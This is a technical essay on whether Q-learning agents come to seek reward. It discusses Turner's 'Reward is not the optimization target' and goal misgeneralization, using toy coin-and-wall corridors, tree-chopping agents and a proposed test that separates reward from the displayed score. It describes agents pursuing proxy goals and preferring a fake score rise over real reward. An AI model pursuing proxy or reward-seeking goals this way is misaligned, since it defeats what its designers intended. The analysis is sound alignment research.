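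### The case that reward only shapes the network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people confuse what reward does in training with what a trained agent aims for. Reward determines how the weights change. Suppose an agent gets reward for putting trash in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that led it to do so, and those were probably about trash and bins. They could have been about reward, but Turner sees no more reason to expect that than to expect an agent trained in a room with blue walls to seek blue walls.

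Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for everything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects.

The essay also defines a "reward optimizer" in a testable way, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly.

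De Font Reaulx makes a similar distinction in slides about reward in human minds. People use reward to explain both what updates a mind and what the mind tries to achieve. De Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals update the mind by providing *evidence* about a separate basic value, which the mind represents as its target.

### Whether the argument covers Q-networks

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so it doesn't cover DQN. Turner allows that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent ends up seeking reward, but thinks the main lessons apply more widely.

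The only value-based method Turner discusses is value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each state's value using the values of the states that can follow it. A huge reward anywhere eventually raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it, and the agent then heads for the reward. Turner accepts this but argues that the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

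This objection is weaker for Atari, where an agent that dies starts a new game. But trying every action is much easier than trying every sequence of actions. Random play would need about 3.6 trillion attempts to find a reward that follows only one sequence of ten moves. Training on 200 million frames gives an agent only 50 million decisions. Van Hasselt's agents never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, so their training contained no reward to pass back to earlier moves.

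Q-learning and policy gradient methods also use reward differently. In the simplest policy gradient method, a reward of 1 makes the action more probable even if the agent gets that reward every time. In Q-learning, the update depends on the difference between the target and the network's estimate. If the game ends with a reward of 1 and the network had estimated 1.5, the update lowers the value of that action. If the network had estimated 1, the value doesn't change. Doubling every reward doubles the correct Q-values, whereas in the simplest policy gradient method it only doubles the size of each step.

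In Q-learning, the size of the reward determines the number the network should output. This counts against Turner's claim that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, which Turner expects to hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. De Font Reaulx's description seems more accurate here, since each reward is evidence about the return. Turner's other claim still holds, because a network can learn the right numbers from features of trash, bins or bricks without any feature that represents reward.

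### A coin, a wall and two weights

Langosco and colleagues emphasize such features, and on their view an agent pursues whatever its features track. They call the reward that designers chose the *intended objective*, and the reward that an agent appears to optimize in a changed environment its *behavioral objective*. The two can differ if training is varied enough to teach robust skills but contains a proxy that correlates with reward.

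A small example shows what this means for a Q-network. An agent stands in a corridor and makes a single choice, left or right. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, and the game ends after the choice. In training, the coin is always on the same side as a wall. For each side, let $c$ be 1 if the coin is there and 0 if not, and let $w$ be the same for the wall. The network computes

$$Q(\text{side}) = a\,c + b\,w$$

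where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The side with the coin and the wall gets $a + b$, and the other side gets 0. The correct values are 1 and 0, so, as with the pellet counter, training has no reason to prefer one pair of weights that add up to 1 to another.

The starting weights then determine the result. Each update changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. If they start at 0 and 0.4, they end at 0.3 and 0.7.

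A hidden layer can make a small initial difference matter more. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each the product of two weights that start out equal, as in a very simple two-layer network. With small steps, each product grows in proportion to its size, so the *ratio* of $a$ to $b$ stays the same. Starting values of 0.01 and 0.05 end at 0.17 and 0.83. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution depends on which strategies a model tries early in reinforcement learning.

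If the coin and the wall are on opposite sides, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$, the coin's side gets a Q-value of 0.3 and the wall's side gets 0.7, so the agent goes to the wall and earns no reward. With frozen weights, it will do this every time.

We can describe this agent as maximizing a wrong estimate of reward or as pursuing the wall. Both descriptions fit this choice, but the second is too simple to predict some other choices that the weights predict. If there is no wall, the agent goes to the coin, because 0.3 is greater than 0. If $c$ counts coins and there are three opposite the wall, their side gets 0.9 and the agent goes to the coins.

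### The same agent with learning switched on

Suppose the agent keeps learning, and each update halves the gap between the estimate and the reward. The coin and the wall stay on opposite sides.

| Decision | Value of coin's side | Value of wall's side | Choice | Reward | New value of that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | wall | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | wall | 0 | 0.175 |
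| 3 | 0.30 | 0.175 | coin | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.175 | coin | 1 | 0.825 |

After two mistakes, the learning agent turns to the coin and stays with it. Whether an agent "pursues the wall" therefore depends on whether it is still learning. Missing rewards don't correct a frozen agent, but a learning agent follows its old cue only until its errors change the ranking of its Q-values.

The cue doesn't disappear completely, though. The weight on the wall stays at 0.175, because a purely greedy agent never goes back there to learn that the wall is worth nothing. If the coin and the wall are later on the same side again, the agent will still choose the correct side, but the network will overvalue it, at up to 1.175. Occasional random actions would fix this by sending the agent back to the wall.

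A DQN would take far longer than two mistakes, because its steps are much smaller and its replay memory covers about 18.5 hours of play, most of which would come from the old corridor for a long time. But the old experience doesn't preserve the wall's weight permanently. It requires only that $a + b = 1$, while the new experience requires that $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the only solution that fits both gives the wall a weight of zero.

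Shah and colleagues observed a similar recovery in an agent that never stopped learning. The agent earned reward in a grid world by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more trees were left. At first it acted randomly and rarely chopped any. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, until it had cut down every tree in most copies of the world. It then earned almost no reward for a long time, but eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop when seven or more did.

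Until the trees ran out, chopping faster had always brought the agent more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". Once the agent was skilled enough to deplete the trees, the two goals required different behavior. Its recovery also depended on the trees continuing to regrow. When Shah and colleagues set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and no further learning could bring them back. They measured how the agent chopped, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to any value estimates.

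An agent with a memory can change its behaviour within a single game even when its weights are frozen. The agent that followed a bad partner through the coloured spheres received its past reward as an input, so it could have responded to the penalties by exploring for the right order, as the researchers would have wanted. Instead, it kept following the partner. An agent can therefore receive its reward as an input and still not act on it. This was an actor-critic agent, and an ordinary DQN gets even less information about its reward, because its input shows reward only through the score display.

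### Errors that move every value and errors that change the order

The wall redirected the agent because it raised the value of only one side. A dark background that added 5 to both values would make them absurd but would not change the agent's choice.

More generally, let a cue change the value of each action $a$ by $\delta_a$. If the agent would otherwise choose $a^*$, the cue makes it prefer another action $a'$ only when

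$$\delta_{a'} - \delta_{a^*} > Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a')$$

If the cue affects both actions' Q-values equally, the left side is zero and their order can't change. A cue can change the agent's choice only if its effects on the two Q-values differ by more than the gap between those values, which can be tiny, as in Seaquest.

This holds for a frozen network making one decision. During training, a cue that raises every value in a state equally can still distort the choice one step earlier, because the target for an action includes the highest value in the next state. Suppose two doors lead to equally good rooms, one dark and one light, and darkness adds 5 to every value in the dark room. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the dark room's door is too high by $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. The agent learns to choose the dark room, even though the darkness doesn't change the order of the actions inside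 it.

Further learning should correct this as the agent keeps playing from the dark room and finds no extra reward there. If training stops before that happens, the preference for the dark door stays in the network. A shared error may therefore still be harmful even if it leaves the greedy action unchanged on the screen where someone measured it.

### Every Q-function maximizes some reward

One might try to settle what a frozen agent pursues by asking which reward function its behaviour maximizes. For a greedy Q-network there is always an answer. Treat each four-frame input as a state, and define

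$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

If the game gave the reward $R_Q$ instead of its own, the network's Q-values would satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. That equation has only one solution, so the Q-values would be correct and the agent would play perfectly. $R_Q$ is close to the real reward where training has made the Bellman error small, but elsewhere it can be anything.

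The chicken that gets stuck in Freeway shows why this proves so little. The picture stays the same, so with the earlier value of 2.1 for staying put,

$$R_Q(s,\text{stay}) = 2.1 - 0.99 \times 2.1 = 0.021$$

The chicken behaves exactly as if the game rewarded it with 0.021 per decision for standing still, but nobody would call earning that reward its goal. Saying that an agent maximizes *some* reward function is therefore uninformative unless the function is simple, or plausible for some other reason.

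The weights $\eta(R)$ in Langosco and colleagues' test can express this requirement. After a record $\tau$ of the agent's behaviour, they become

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

A common choice for $p(\tau \mid R)$ makes a path's probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the path. In the corridor, one candidate reward gives 1 for reaching the coin and the other gives 1 for reaching the wall. In the training levels, any given path has the same probability under both rewards, so the agent's behavior there can't distinguish them. When the coin and the wall are on opposite sides, a trip to the wall has a probability of 0.73 under the wall reward and 0.27 under the coin reward. After five such trips, the wall reward is about 148 times as probable as the coin reward, if the two were equally probable at the start.

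This identifies the wall as a proxy but doesn't recover the weights the network gives the coin and the wall. A reward of 0.3 for the coin and 0.7 for the wall matches what the network computes, yet it gives each trip to the wall a probability of only 0.60. After five trips, the formula favours the pure wall reward over this one by 2.7 to 1. The formula assumes that an agent with mixed rewards would sometimes go to the coin, but a greedy agent always chooses the larger value, however small the difference. For a Q-network, reading the values directly is more informative than inferring a goal from its choices.

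### Why training on many games might change the answer

A general feature for "reward is coming" would add little to a DQN trained on Breakout, because the bricks and ball already predict the reward. Such a feature might be more useful in a single network trained on many games.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, sufficiently varied training can select for reward-seeking even if it starts out very improbable. The boundary between selecting for reward-seeking and selecting for the other behaviours is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Turner also allows that a broad range of tasks may strengthen reward-based thinking, because each task reinforces its own skills only in its own setting.

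A linear version shows how this could work for values. Suppose a network learns $n$ games. In each game, a feature specific to that game predicts a reward of 1, and so does a feature that all the games share, such as a flashing light. All the weights start at zero. The specific weights each learn from one game, while the shared weight learns from all of them and grows $n$ times as fast. They end at

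$$\text{shared} = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{specific} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With one game, both weights end at 0.5. If a single network were trained on all 49 games from the 2015 experiments, the shared feature would get a weight of 0.98. Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each game, so their networks could not have favored a shared feature in this way.

Even then, the network would have learned to assign high value to a light that accompanies reward. Turning the light on without giving a reward would mislead the network as the wall did, and it would do so in all 49 games.

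### Offering reward without its usual signs

Turner's definition requires a choice between reward and the things that normally come with it. A researcher could give a Q-network this choice by adding a fork to a simple game. If the agent goes left, the displayed score rises by 1 but the agent receives no reward. If it goes right, it receives a reward of 1 and the displayed score doesn't change. The two paths then lead to the same place.

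An ordinary DQN with frozen weights can't base its choice on the hidden reward, because identical frames produce identical Q-values whatever reward follows. The agent will go left or right depending on what the fork looks like, so this version of the experiment can show at most which visible features affect the choice.

The test becomes more interesting with learning switched on. Suppose earlier training left the network adding $k$ to every value when the display is one point higher, and let $V$ be its value for the place after the fork without that addition. The targets for the two directions are

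$$y_{\text{left}} = 0 + 0.99\,(V + k), \qquad y_{\text{right}} = 1 + 0.99\,V$$

The left target is higher whenever $k$ is above about 1.01. With $k = 2$, it is higher by 0.98, and the agent learns to choose a rise in the score that brings no reward over the real reward. As the agent keeps playing from there, the inflated values should fall until the value of going right is higher by 1 and the agent switches. If a higher score has meant that less reward is left, as with the pellet counter, $k$ is negative and the agent should learn to go right without first learning to go left.

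It is therefore useful to measure how long the agent stays with the display before it switches. An agent that never preferred the display probably gave it little positive weight, while one that took thousands of games to switch relied on it heavily. The researcher would also have to swap the two sides and repeat the test with several networks, since an agent may just have a habit of turning left.

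A second fork could separate reward from the task. One path would let the agent break bricks for no reward, and the other would give a reward with nothing happening on the screen. With enough exploration, a Q-learning agent should end up taking the rewarded path, as long as its network can learn to tell the paths apart. By Turner's definition, the agent would count as a reward optimizer while it is learning. If the researcher froze the network and moved the reward to the other path, the agent would keep taking the path that used to be rewarded, because the reward affected its choices only through updates to the network.

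Anyone running such a test also has to specify which reward they mean. Olli Järviniemi, in a review of Turner's essay, complains that "maximizing reward" can refer to several things. For a DQN, it could mean maximizing the clipped reward or the score. Suppose one path in Pacman leads to two ordinary pellets and another leads to the 100-point bonus box, at the same distance. Discounted from the time of the first reward, the pellets are worth $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$ in clipped reward and the box is worth 1. A DQN with perfect Q-values would take the pellets and give up 98 points, without relying on any proxy for the reward it was trained on.
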